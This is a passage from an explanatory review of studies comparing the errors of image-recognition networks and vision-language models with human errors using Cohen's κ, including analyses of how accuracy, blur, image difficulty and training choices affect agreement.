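A larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered images. The models were often as accurate as people. The images included the three altered sets from 2020, a set of sketches and a set of photographs in the style of paintings. The other twelve sets used distortions such as blur, noise, low contrast, false colours and rotation, most of them at several strengths. The study, its images and its code became the benchmark known as model-vs-human.

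An earlier experiment covered the same twelve distortions but showed different images to different people, so nobody could compare the participants image by image. The experimenters therefore collected new responses. Participants sat in a darkened room at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen, after 320 practice trials. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain. This was meant to make the comparison with feedforward networks fairer, but people might have done better with more time. The final data consist of 85,120 trials from 90 participants, including 16,000 trials from the 2020 comparison. Each of the twelve distortions had only four participants.

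The models were more varied than the sixteen in 2020. Besides 24 standard networks, they included vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), networks trained on unlabelled images, and networks trained on up to 940 million images. For each model, the study reports the average κ with people over all 17 sets. The average excludes the easiest version of each distortion and any version so severe that people were right less than 20% of the time.

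The table shows some of the results. Accuracy is also an average over the altered images.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 56% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
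| AlexNet | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 43% | 0.165 |

Several of the best models matched or exceeded people in accuracy on most of the image sets, but none came close to inter-human consistency, which Wolff and colleagues put at 0.43 for this benchmark. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions, had the highest κ. Its κ is about a third of the way from ResNet-50's to the human value. A later network trained on 4 billion images equals CLIP's 0.281, according to ecosyste.ms' *modelvshuman*, a copy of the benchmark's public page.

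The averages combine two patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflict and blur), people were more accurate than the models. On these sets, a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly, and models trained on more data came closer to people in both accuracy and κ. On sketches, CLIP and SWSL agreed with people more than with standard networks, which no earlier model had done. On the other twelve sets, models were more accurate than people, and the more accurate models were no more consistent with people than the less accurate ones.

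The limits on κ would produce some of this contrast by themselves, since the highest possible κ rises as a network's accuracy approaches people's and falls once the network is more accurate than they are. Noisy Student is the clearest example. It had the highest accuracy of all 52 models, well above that of people, and a κ hardly better than AlexNet's. Its outcomes matched people's on 76% of trials, more than any other model's did, but chance would produce most of that agreement at such accuracies.

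Accuracy does not explain every difference in κ. Five of the models were ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to fool it. From the weakest to the strongest adversarial training, κ with people rose from 0.178 to 0.203, 0.224, 0.239 and 0.240. Average accuracy stayed between 50% and 55% and was lowest for the network with the highest κ. Shape bias increased at every step, so these networks may have become more consistent with people because they relied more on outlines. Networks with similar average accuracy can still differ on single image sets. The adversarially trained networks lost about half of their accuracy when the images were rotated by 90 degrees.

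### Why CLIP stood out

CLIP differs from a standard network in its amount of training data, source of labels, training objective and architecture. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which of these mattered.

The amount of data was probably not enough by itself, because Noisy Student had learned from 300 million images and had a low κ. This comparison is imperfect because Noisy Student learned partly from labels that another network had generated, and its accuracy was so far above people's that its κ was bound to be lower.

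To test whether the labels were the reason, the researchers had CLIP relabel all the ImageNet images and trained two copies of ResNet-50 on the new labels. One copy learned CLIP's single best label for each image, and the other learned its full set of probabilities. Neither was much more accurate on the altered images or more consistent with people than an ordinary ResNet-50. Better labels for the same photographs are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

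The training objective did not explain the result either. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the vision transformer did poorly on the altered images. The researchers concluded that the objective and the architecture work together, but did not identify how.

A regression over all 52 models supports the idea that training data matters more generally. Models trained on more than ImageNet had a higher κ with people, and transformers did too, to a lesser degree. The training objective had no clear effect of its own, though it seemed to change how much the extra data raised κ. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in κ. Because the models were ready-made and often differed in several ways at once, the regression cannot separate causes as an experiment could.

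### How much of the gap is real

The 2021 data allow a better test of the gap between people and networks than the 2020 data, because the best models were closer to people in accuracy. The average squared difference in accuracy between a model and each person was 0.023 for CLIP, the smallest of any model, and 0.087 for ResNet-50. These correspond to typical differences of about 15 and 30 percentage points.

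For a person who is 70% accurate, the highest possible κ with a network is 0.69 if the network is 15 points less accurate and 0.58 if it is 15 points more accurate. Both limits are well above the inter-human κ of 0.43, so CLIP could have matched inter-human consistency despite the difference in accuracy. For a network 30 points less accurate than the person, the limit is 0.44, so ResNet-50 could have matched inter-human consistency only with nearly the maximum possible agreement. These limits are rough because the accuracy differences vary between image sets. They suggest that the gap between CLIP and people is real but smaller than the κ values of 0.281 and 0.43 imply, and that ResNet-50's κ exaggerates how much it differs from people.

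Klein and colleagues raised the same concern in 2025. They plotted the accuracies behind every comparison in the benchmark and found that pairs of people were closer in accuracy than pairs of a person and a model, so one would already expect higher κ values for people. They also explain that the benchmark cannot simply drop the badly mismatched conditions, because these differ from model to model and the models' scores would no longer be comparable.

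### Which differences survive resampling

The 2021 study reported κ without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues added them by bootstrapping the entire calculation 10,000 times, from the κ values in single conditions to the average over the 17 sets. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than models were with people, so the main result was not due to a lucky selection of images. Resampling does not address the problem of unequal accuracy, though, because accuracies stay roughly the same in every new sample.

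The ranking of the models was less certain. Each model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours, and the models in second to seventh place all had κ values between 0.237 and 0.252.

Klein and colleagues also compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between the original ranking and the resampled ones, τ averaged 0.88. The two shares add up to 1, so about 94% of pairs keep their order and 6% swap. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, of which about 80 swap in a typical resample. Klein and colleagues mistakenly interpret 0.88 as the probability that a pair keeps its order.

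The ranking is therefore more stable than the paper's own figure implies. It can distinguish CLIP from AlexNet, but not the third model from the fourth. Results for a single distortion are much less certain than the average. For example, Klein and colleagues report wide intervals for phase scrambling, which disrupts the structure of an image. The intervals also don't account for the choice of participants, and most of the image sets had only four participants.

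Brain-Score has a similar problem. One of its behavioural measures is κ with people, calculated using the human responses from the 2021 study. For each condition, the benchmark divides a model's κ by inter-human consistency. Klein and colleagues reversed this step to recover the original values for the 30 models with the highest κ. A CLIP-trained vision transformer again ranked first. The intervals for the others were so wide that any of the top ten could have been second.

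This part of the re-analysis is less direct because Brain-Score does not store the models' answers to individual images. Klein and colleagues simulated them with their copying model, which requires the accuracy of both classifiers. They knew the people's accuracy but not the models', so they used the midpoint of the range of accuracies that each model's κ allows. Assuming the lowest possible accuracy instead gives the narrowest intervals, but they think the wider ones are probably closer to the truth.

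## Later vision models compared with humans

On the 2021 benchmark, model-vs-human, the best of 52 models had a κ of 0.281 with people, while people averaged 0.43 with one another. Researchers have since tested networks with billions of weights, image generators, and language models that accept pictures, and many of these recognise distorted objects about as well as people or better. Their errors usually resemble people's errors only slightly more than CLIP's did, although a few recent models may be exceptions.

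In all these comparisons, a newer model may look "less human" partly because it is more accurate, since its κ with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%.

### Very large networks and image generators

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared newer models with the same 90 people on the benchmark's 17 sets of altered images. One was ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on 4 billion images. Three others were generators, which normally produce a picture from a written description.

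Image generators can also classify images. The researchers added random noise to a test image and had Imagen or Stable Diffusion reconstruct it once for each category, using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The model's answer was the category whose reconstruction came closest to the original. The third generator, Parti, directly calculates how likely an image is for a given prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
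|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 |
| CLIP | 71% | 0.28 |
| Stable Diffusion | 69% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 80% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-L, a smaller vision transformer | 73% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 0.21 |

ViT-22B is 24 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50, but its κ with humans is only 0.05 higher. Its accuracy may have limited its κ, since people average 72% on these images. Accuracy cannot explain the differences in κ between Imagen, CLIP and ViT-L, which range from 0.21 to 0.31, because all three models are about as accurate as people on average.

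On the cue-conflict images, the generators' errors were more like people's than like those of ordinary classifiers, which mostly resembled one another. In an old debate about human vision, some researchers think the brain recognises objects by working out what could have produced the image, which requires something like a generator. If learning to generate images made Imagen's errors more like people's, that would be some evidence for their view.

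### Blurring the images

Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation for Imagen's result. As a classifier, Imagen takes images of only 64 by 64 pixels, while many networks take 224 by 224. Shrinking an image, like blurring it, is a form of low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure.

They tested this explanation on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an openly available CLIP network that is not a generator. They changed only the input images and did not retrain the network. For the human comparison, they reused existing responses from people who had seen the images without the extra blur.

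| Images given to OpenCLIP | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 78% | 0.28 |
| Shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, then enlarged | 75% | 0.35 |
| Blurred | 72% | 0.37 |
| Passed through a learned filter | 73% | 0.38 |

Shrinking the images raised an ordinary classifier's κ above Imagen's 0.31, so a high κ does not require a generator. The other two generators fit this explanation. They took larger images, 512 pixels wide for Stable Diffusion and 256 for Parti, and neither had a higher κ than CLIP. Both classified cue-conflict images mainly by outline, with a shape bias above 90%, compared with 57% for CLIP. Learning to generate images may therefore affect which cues a model uses, even if it does not make the model's errors much more like those of humans.

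Blurring closed about 60% of the gap between OpenCLIP's original κ and inter-human consistency. Wolff and colleagues attribute the gain to the limits of human sight. The eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing remove fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. The contrast sensitivity function describes this loss by giving the faintest contrast at which people can see stripes of a given width. The amount of blur that produced the highest κ was close to the amount that best approximates this function.

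The values of 0.37 and 0.38 are probably somewhat too high, because Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur that worked best on the benchmark and trained the learned filter on the same images and human responses that they used to score it. A filter built from the contrast sensitivity function is a better test, because its shape came from a model of human sight published in 1979. It gave a κ of 0.365, so little of the gain can be due to tuning.

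Blurring also raised κ for almost all the other models tested, though beyond a certain point more blur lowered it again. Training on blurred images has been less successful. According to Wolff and colleagues, earlier networks trained that way had κ values well below 0.2. They suggest that such training makes a network less susceptible to blur, so it no longer makes the errors that people make when detail is missing.

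### Accuracy as an explanation

Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to the human average of 72% and raised its κ from 0.28 to 0.37. The matched accuracy alone does not explain this rise. By a rough calculation from these averages, κ would have fallen to about 0.24 if the network had lost the same six points through errors on randomly chosen images. The errors that blurring introduced must therefore have tended to fall on images that people also got wrong.

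Wolff and colleagues also calculated the highest κ possible at each level of accuracy, which peaks at 0.674. The benchmark has 46 conditions, each with one type of distortion at one strength. For each condition, they listed the highest possible κ at every accuracy and dropped any option that another beat on both accuracy and κ. They then combined the conditions one at a time, again dropping the inferior combinations at each step.

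The result is a Pareto frontier, a curve on which a model can gain accuracy only by losing κ. All the models tested were well below it. The trade-off does not yet limit the blurred OpenCLIP network, which could still become both more accurate and more consistent with people.

The frontier is less useful for judging whether accuracy lowered a particular model's κ, because it is calculated for a model that distributes its correct answers over the conditions in the way that maximizes κ, and real models do not. ViT-22B averages 80%, but its accuracy could be close to 100% on some distortions and much lower on others. Where it is nearly perfect, its κ must be close to 0 however it processes the images, which lowers its average κ. Part of the gap between its 0.26 and the human 0.43 is therefore probably due to accuracy. Estimating how much would require calculating the highest possible κ at ViT-22B's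 accuracy in each condition.

Wolff and colleagues think the trade-off is more than arithmetic. They argue that a machine more accurate than people must be using features that people do not use, so its errors should differ too. The frontier cannot establish this claim about how models work, but the blurring experiment gives it some support, because removing detail that people can barely see made the network less accurate and its errors more like people's.

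### Harder images

Researchers can also avoid the problem of near-perfect accuracy by using more difficult images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to use them. Models such as CLIP learn from web images, which already include blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. Good results on these distortions may therefore reflect training on similar images rather than an ability to handle new distortions.

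Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One replaces each tile of a photograph with another small picture of similar colour. The other five redraw the photograph as short vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with patches of other photographs, or alternate very light and very dark squares across it. Each distortion has five levels of difficulty, from very easy to nearly impossible. Nineteen people labelled 600 images each, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds and choosing one of 16 categories.

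EVA-G, a large vision transformer, was the most accurate of the 58 models at 67.5%, while ResNet-50 was right on only 20% of the images. People averaged 47%, and the best person scored 55%. At these accuracies, the κ between EVA-G and an average person could be as high as 0.60, so a ceiling effect would not explain a low value.

Li and colleagues give the range of κ between models and people as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another. They conclude that the best models now outperform people by using strategies unlike human ones. The κ values are weak evidence for this because each person saw different images, which leaves only one human response per image and no way to measure consistency between people. On the model-vs-human benchmark, κ between people averages 0.43, which is within the first range.

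Li and colleagues also appear to have calculated κ over all the human responses together, not separately for each distortion strength as model-vs-human does. Mixing easy and hard images raises κ by itself, so the LAION-C values may overstate how often models and people have trouble with the same photographs.

Accuracy on single distortions is better evidence that the models use different information than people do. When patches of other photographs covered the image, people averaged 29% accuracy and EVA-G 53%. At the distortion's greatest strength, the patches hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognise such images from the visible parts of the background, which people apparently do much less.

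### Silhouettes at equal accuracy

Athreya and Malladi provide a more direct test, because many of their models had nearly the same accuracy. They tested 45 models on 80 of the 160 silhouettes from the 2020 experiment, using the responses of the same ten people for comparison. Fifteen models were encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers. The other thirty were vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Twenty-three of the vision-language models were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

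The researchers used the remaining 80 silhouettes to adapt the encoders to the task. For each category, they averaged an encoder's output over these silhouettes, then gave each test silhouette the label of the nearest average. This brought ResNet-50 to 74% accuracy, close to the human 72%, whereas the networks in 2020 had averaged 45%. Its κ with humans was 0.315, compared with 0.489 between humans, and unequal accuracy cannot explain this difference.

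The next table shows some of the models that labelled between 60 and 63 of the 80 silhouettes correctly.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Vision-language | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | Vision-language | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | Vision-language | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| CLIP | Encoder | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Vision-language | 78.7% | 0.389 |
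| SigLIP 2 | Encoder | 78.7% | 0.302 |
| ViT-B/16 | Encoder | 76.2% | 0.218 |

Accuracy is almost constant, but κ ranges from 0.218 to 0.589. This answers the objection about accuracy better than Athreya and Malladi's own argument. They point out that κ is a rescaled covariance and claim that accuracy does not constrain it, which is roughly true for models with 75% accuracy but not for models close to 100%.

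Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of them reached the inter-human κ. These were the first three in the table and GPT-5.4-Pro, which had a κ of 0.493 at 85% accuracy. The median κ of the other thirty was 78% of the inter-human value. More accurate models tended to have a slightly higher κ, with a rank correlation of 0.38, so the paper's title, *More Accurate, Less Human*, does not describe the overall trend. However, in 37% of pairs the more accurate model had the lower κ.

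Claude Opus 4.6's κ of 0.589 is above the human average of 0.489 but within the human range. That average covers 45 pairs of people, whose individual values range from 0.150 to 0.812. Athreya and Malladi also compared each person with the other nine as a group, much as they had compared the models with all ten. The most typical person had a κ of 0.616 with the others, which is higher than the best model's.

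The ranking of the best models is uncertain because each made only about 20 errors. For a model with Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy, moving one error from a silhouette that everyone else got right to one that everyone else got wrong would raise κ by about 0.07. Three such changes would be enough to eliminate the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The highest of 45 imprecise values is also likely to be too high, since chance partly determines which model ranks first. It is safer to conclude that several recent models are close to inter-human consistency on silhouettes than to name one as the most human.

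### Vision-language models on other tasks

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) used cue-conflict images to compare vision-language models with ten people and with networks trained on ImageNet. It found that the vision-language models' errors were more like people's than the ImageNet networks' were. Only the answer that matches the outline counts as correct on these images, so a model that relies on outlines, as people do, also comes closer to people in accuracy, which leaves more room for a high κ. This makes it hard to separate the effect on κ of shape bias, one proposed cause of human-like errors, from the effect of accuracy.

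A model can make human-like errors on silhouettes without giving human-like answers on other tasks. In another of Athreya and Malladi's tasks, models chose the odd one out from photographs of three objects. Claude Opus 4.6 made the most common human choice on 40% of 500 such sets, and GPT-5.5 did so on 56%. Always choosing the same position would have scored 39%. Across the study's four tasks, models that ranked high on one task often did not rank high on another, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.62. The other two tasks involved the colours of chart marks and the number of coloured groups in a scatterplot. The study gave no κ for these two tasks or for the odd-one-out task.

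### Unusual poses

Researchers can also match the accuracies of people and models by making the task harder only for the people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) did this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* by limiting people's viewing time. They rendered 147 images of 51 objects without a background, upright and in unusual rotations. Twenty-four people, five vision networks and seven vision-language models chose between two labels for each image they saw.

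With unlimited time, people correctly identified 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best vision network reached 70.1%, and the best vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached 97.7%. In the timed version, half the people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering noise. Their accuracy on rotated objects fell to about the level of the vision networks. Ollikka and colleagues used κ to compare the errors and found that people under time pressure still made different mistakes from the networks. They conclude that people recognise such objects by different mechanisms from the networks, and that the extra viewing time allows additional mental processes.

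Matching accuracy removes one explanation for the difference, but the design introduces two others. Ollikka and colleagues selected 45 of the 96 rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, misclassified them, and they used its wrong answer as the alternative label. Such images are likely to be harder for other networks than for people. To check how this selection affected accuracy, they looked only at the rotated images that EfficientNet got right. On those, the best vision network's accuracy rose to 82%, still well below that of people with unlimited time.

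Guessing also lowers κ when there are only two options. Suppose two observers recognise exactly the same 40% of the images and guess on the rest. Each will be right about 70% of the time, but their κ will average only 0.29, because their lucky guesses will often fall on different images.

### Mental rotation

In the last comparison, the accuracies match exactly but are close to 100%. In mental rotation, a person sees two objects made of cubes from different angles and decides whether they are the same object or mirror images. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents a network designed to imitate how people do this. The network forms a three-dimensional representation of each object, describes the arrangement of the cubes in symbols, and rotates one representation if the two views are too far apart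 to compare.

Nineteen people did the task in virtual reality, and data from fifteen of them were analyzed. In one version, they could turn one of the objects with a thumbstick. The network had similar accuracy and a similar typical number of turns, which was about one for objects seen from different angles.

To compare errors, the researchers sorted the human sessions into two groups that had seen the same 550 trials. The first group and the network each got 96.18% of the trials right, and the second group got 94.73%. The error counts in the table were calculated from these accuracies and the published κ values.

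| Pair | Errors made by each | Errors in common | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and first group | 21 and 21 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Network and second group | 21 and 29 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| First and second group | 21 and 29 | 5 | 1.1 | 0.163 |

The network and the first group were equally accurate, so high accuracy did not force the first value to be near 0. However, the three values are hard to interpret because they depend on only one, three and five shared errors. Independent classifiers would share three or more errors about 10% of the time, and five or more less than 1% of the time. The two human groups therefore probably agree beyond chance, though only weakly, and many of their errors may be lapses of attention.

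Khazoum and colleagues conclude that their network does not capture people's errors. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but they give little basis for distinguishing a network whose errors are unrelated to what people find difficult from one whose errors match people's as weakly as people's errors match one another's.

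## Networks that differ in one training choice

Networks agree with one another much more than they agree with people. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average κ between two networks in the 2020 experiment was 0.48, 0.62 and 0.67 for the three altered image sets. The highest κ for any pair was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks from the same family, such as two ResNets, agreed somewhat more on average than networks from different families, but κ was high in both cases.

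Unequal accuracy matters less here than in the comparisons with people, because most pairs of networks were within about ten percentage points of each other. However, all sixteen networks had learned from the same ImageNet photographs and labels. Their agreement could come from the shared data, similar designs, or the test images.

### Agreement on ordinary photographs

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, had already found high agreement on unaltered photographs. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers (2,145 pairs), from AlexNet to much newer designs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. These figures give a κ of about 0.6.

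Mania and colleagues were interested in the reuse of test sets. When researchers test thousands of models on the same images, some will score well by luck, and the researchers may keep those. But models that succeed and fail on the same images score too high or too low together, so each additional model adds less risk of a misleading score. Mania and colleagues calculated that the similarity they observed lets researchers test about four times as many models on ImageNet with the same statistical guarantee.

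They found similar agreement beyond chance on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Twenty networks from an automated search over architectures averaged 96.8% accuracy, and two of them had the same outcome on 97.5% of the images. Chance alone gives 93.8% at that accuracy, so κ is again about 0.6, although the raw agreement is higher than the 85% on ImageNet.

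A follow-up, *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), looked at the images that a weaker ImageNet model gets right and a stronger one gets wrong. There were fewer such images when the difference in accuracy was larger. The stronger models mostly got the same images right as the weaker ones, plus some others.

### Changing one choice at a time

The 66 classifiers differ in many ways. To separate the possible causes, Meding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and compared it with networks whose training differed in one respect.

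| Training choice | Change from the base network |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Different random seed |
| Data order | Different random seed |
| Hardware | Small random variations in the graphics card's arithmetic |
| Length | 1 or 10 more epochs |
| Optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) | A different form of momentum |
| Batch size (images per update) | 128 instead of 256 |
| Learning rate (initial size of the updates) | 0.148 to 0.152 instead of 0.1 |
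| Architecture | DenseNet-121 |
| Training data | Half of ImageNet |

In another condition, they changed the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, data order and starting weights together. They also trained two networks on separate halves of ImageNet and compared them.

All the networks labelled between 65.9% and 71.5% of the validation images correctly, and κ was around 0.7 whichever training choice differed. Changing the architecture affected κ about as much as small variations in the hardware's arithmetic did. Even the two networks that had no training images in common agreed about as much as the others.

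At 69% accuracy, a κ of 0.7 means that one network is right and the other wrong on about 6,400 of the 50,000 validation images, and that the two share about 79% of their errors. The base network's own decisions changed about as much during training. An average of 12.37% of them, or about 6,200 images, changed from one epoch to the next, even when accuracy hardly moved. That average includes the early epochs, when a network is still learning quickly, so decisions probably changed less in the last few epochs.

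The changes were fairly modest. Every network in this part of the study was convolutional, a common design for images, and was trained with ImageNet's labels. Meding and colleagues also kept the learning rates within a narrow range so that accuracy would stay the same. Within these limits, the result held when they used VGG-11 or DenseNet-121 as the base network, and when they replaced ImageNet with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures.

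The result also held for images of pure noise. Meding and colleagues made 100 classes of noise images that differed only in the standard deviation of their pixel values, which rose in steps of 1 from 1 in the first class to 100 in the last. Telling class 1 from class 2 is easy, but telling class 99 from class 100 is very hard. Networks trained on these images had similarly high κ values, although the images contain no objects, outlines or textures. Large differences in difficulty between inputs therefore seem to be enough to make networks' errors consistent.

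### Trivial and impossible images

Meding and colleagues counted how many of thirteen networks, the base network and its variants, classified each ImageNet validation image correctly. All thirteen were right on 48.2% of the images and all thirteen were wrong on 14.3%. On the remaining 37.5%, some were right and others wrong. If every image were equally hard and the networks' errors were independent, all thirteen would be right on only about 0.8% of the images and all thirteen would be wrong on almost none.

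They then repeated the count with eleven models chosen to be as different as possible. These included CLIP, a vision transformer, a recurrent network, an adversarially trained network, and a network trained on images in the style of paintings. Many differ in both training objective and data, so the comparison does not isolate a single choice. The result was still similar, with 46.0% of the images "trivial", 11.5% "impossible" and 42.5% in between. The paper's wording suggests that an image could count as trivial or impossible even if one model's result differed from the rest, so requiring all eleven to match would give a larger in-between group.

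Whole classes differ in difficulty too. The base network was almost always right about some classes, such as three-toed sloths, but was right only about 10% of the time on the hardest, which included screens, ladles and letter openers.

People can often tell which photographs networks will get wrong. Nine people saw 149 pairs of photographs, each with one image that every network had got right and one that every network had got wrong. They identified the harder image 81% of the time on average, and the least accurate person did so 72% of the time. People can recognise that a photograph will be hard for a network without misclassifying it themselves, so this result is consistent with the low κ between people and networks.

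In a second experiment, eight people described 300 photographs. Networks were right 64% of the time on photographs with a clear main object category and 37% on those without one. They were right 61% of the time when the objects were presented normally and 34% when they were presented very oddly. Many impossible images may therefore show several things, while ImageNet accepts only one label.

Incorrect labels are another possible cause. Meding and colleagues used an automatic tool to mark 5,000 validation images with suspected label errors, and concluded that these account for only a small part of the impossible images. The tool may have missed some errors, so it would be useful to repeat the count with the corrected labels from Volkov and colleagues.

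### How difficulty produces agreement

A short calculation gives the κ that a mix of easy and hard images produces by itself. Let q be the probability that a network from some group classifies a particular image correctly, which is 1 minus the item difficulty (the share of networks in the group that get the image wrong). If the networks' outcomes on the image are independent given q, two networks are both right with probability q².

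Over the whole test set, accuracy p is the average of q, and the share of images that both networks get right, r, is the average of q². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

r = p² + Var(q).

When two classifiers have the same accuracy p, the formula for κ in terms of r becomes κ = (r − p²)/(p(1 − p)). Substituting for r gives

κ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p)).

If all images are equally hard, q does not vary and κ is 0. The variance of q is greatest when every q is either 0 or 1, where it equals p(1 − p) and κ is 1. For networks of this kind, κ therefore measures how unevenly difficulty is distributed over the test set.

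The shares for the eleven models give a rough example, if each in-between image is a coin flip with a q of 0.5.

| Images | Share | q | Share × q | Share × q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.460 | 1 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Impossible | 0.115 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In between | 0.425 | 0.5 | 0.2125 | 0.106 |
| All | 1 | | 0.6725 | 0.566 |

The accuracy p is 0.6725, close to the eleven models' average of 0.689. Dividing the variance of q, which is 0.566 − 0.6725² = 0.114, by p(1 − p) = 0.220 gives a κ of about 0.52. Two networks that only guess on every in-between image would therefore appear to agree quite strongly.

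The thirteen ResNet-18 variants have a κ of around 0.7. This is higher than the 0.58 that coin flips on their in-between images would give, probably because those images also vary in difficulty. If the number of networks that get an in-between image right were spread evenly from one to twelve, κ would average 0.67.

Mania and colleagues considered a similar but simpler model, in which some images are easy for every classifier and the classifiers err independently on the rest. They noted that real ImageNet classifiers do not fit it exactly. To match an average accuracy of 75.6% and an agreement of 85%, about 65% of the images would have to be easy, and each classifier would be right on about 31% of the others. Because the model has no impossible images, it predicts that practically no image would be misclassified by all 66 classifiers, but the actual share was 4.7%.

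The formula also assumes that networks have nothing in common except the difficulty of the images. This assumption can fail in a mixed group. For example, if two networks rely on texture and a third relies on outlines, the first two will agree more than either agrees with the third. The formula then describes the average pair better than any individual pair.

### Removing the unanimous images

To test whether the trivial and impossible images were responsible for the agreement, Meding and colleagues removed them and recalculated κ on the rest, without retraining the networks. κ fell sharply, in many cases almost to 0, and they concluded that the test set had obscured real differences between models.

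One objection is that selecting images in this way must lower κ. With two networks, the effect is extreme. Removing every image that both get right or both get wrong leaves only images that exactly one network gets right, so their overlap is 0. If the networks are equally accurate, κ is then −1, even if they agreed on 99% of the original test set.

The effect weakens as the number of networks, m, increases. Suppose that exactly one network is wrong on each remaining image and that all the networks are equally accurate. Each network is then wrong on 1/m of the images, and any two of them split on 2/m. Chance would produce splits on 2(m − 1)/m² of the images, so

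κ = 1 − (2/m) / (2(m − 1)/m²) = −1/(m − 1).

This is −1 for two networks but only −0.1 for eleven.

Meding and colleagues reply that the fall in κ does not follow trivially from removing the images. κ compares two networks at a time, and two networks can still agree or disagree on an image that divides the larger group. They are right that κ can remain high. If exactly one of eleven networks is wrong on each image in half of the remaining set, exactly one is right on each image in the other half, and each network is the exception equally often in each half, κ is 0.64.

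However, removing images on which all networks had the same outcome can never raise κ. The number of images on which two networks split stays the same, while the number of splits expected by chance goes down. Since κ is 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected splits, it has to fall. Therefore only the size of the fall, not the fall itself, can be evidence of hidden differences.

The κ on the in-between images can be estimated from figures that were already known. For two of the ResNet-18 variants, one is right and the other wrong on about 6,400 images, all among the 18,750 in-between images. The variants are right on about 56% of the in-between images, so chance would give about 9,300 such splits, and κ there should be about 0.3. If their κ on the full test set is 0.65 instead of 0.7, the estimate falls to about 0.2. Values close to 0 are therefore more likely to come from the eleven very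 different models than from a typical pair of variants.

The same calculation applies to every training choice. A network with a new seed and a network with a new architecture had similar accuracies and about the same κ with the base network on the full test set, so their κ with it on the in-between images must also be similar. Removing the easy and hard images cannot show that changing the architecture has a larger effect than changing the seed.

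Meding and colleagues take a κ of 0 on the in-between images as a sign that the networks' different designs led them to learn independent decision boundaries. But κ is also 0 whenever those images are all equally hard and the outcomes are otherwise random, which could happen with copies of a single design. To attribute the disagreement to design, researchers would have to show that it exceeds the disagreement between copies trained from different seeds.

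Choosing the in-between images with one group of networks and measuring κ between networks outside that group could also avoid most of the selection problem. With thirteen networks, the correction may be small. For example, if q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two of the thirteen networks used to select the images would have an average κ of 0.22 on them, while two new networks would have 0.26.

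### What the random seed changes

Repeating the same training many times shows how much of the disagreement comes from chance. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 700 copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, 100 for each of seven sources or combinations of sources of randomness. The average accuracy was about 90%. Two copies gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, 10.5% when only the hardware's arithmetic varied, and 10.7% when everything varied together.

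These figures count every image on which the two copies give different labels, including images that both get wrong. The share of images that only one copy gets right must be lower, so κ is at least 0.41.

The sources have similar effects because training magnifies very small differences. Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, roughly 5 parts in 10 billion, and kept everything else the same. After three epochs, the two networks' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points. By the end of training both were about 90% accurate, but over many repetitions such changes produced roughly as much variation as any other source. Any random element that alters the weights at all will therefore have about the same effect as a new seed.

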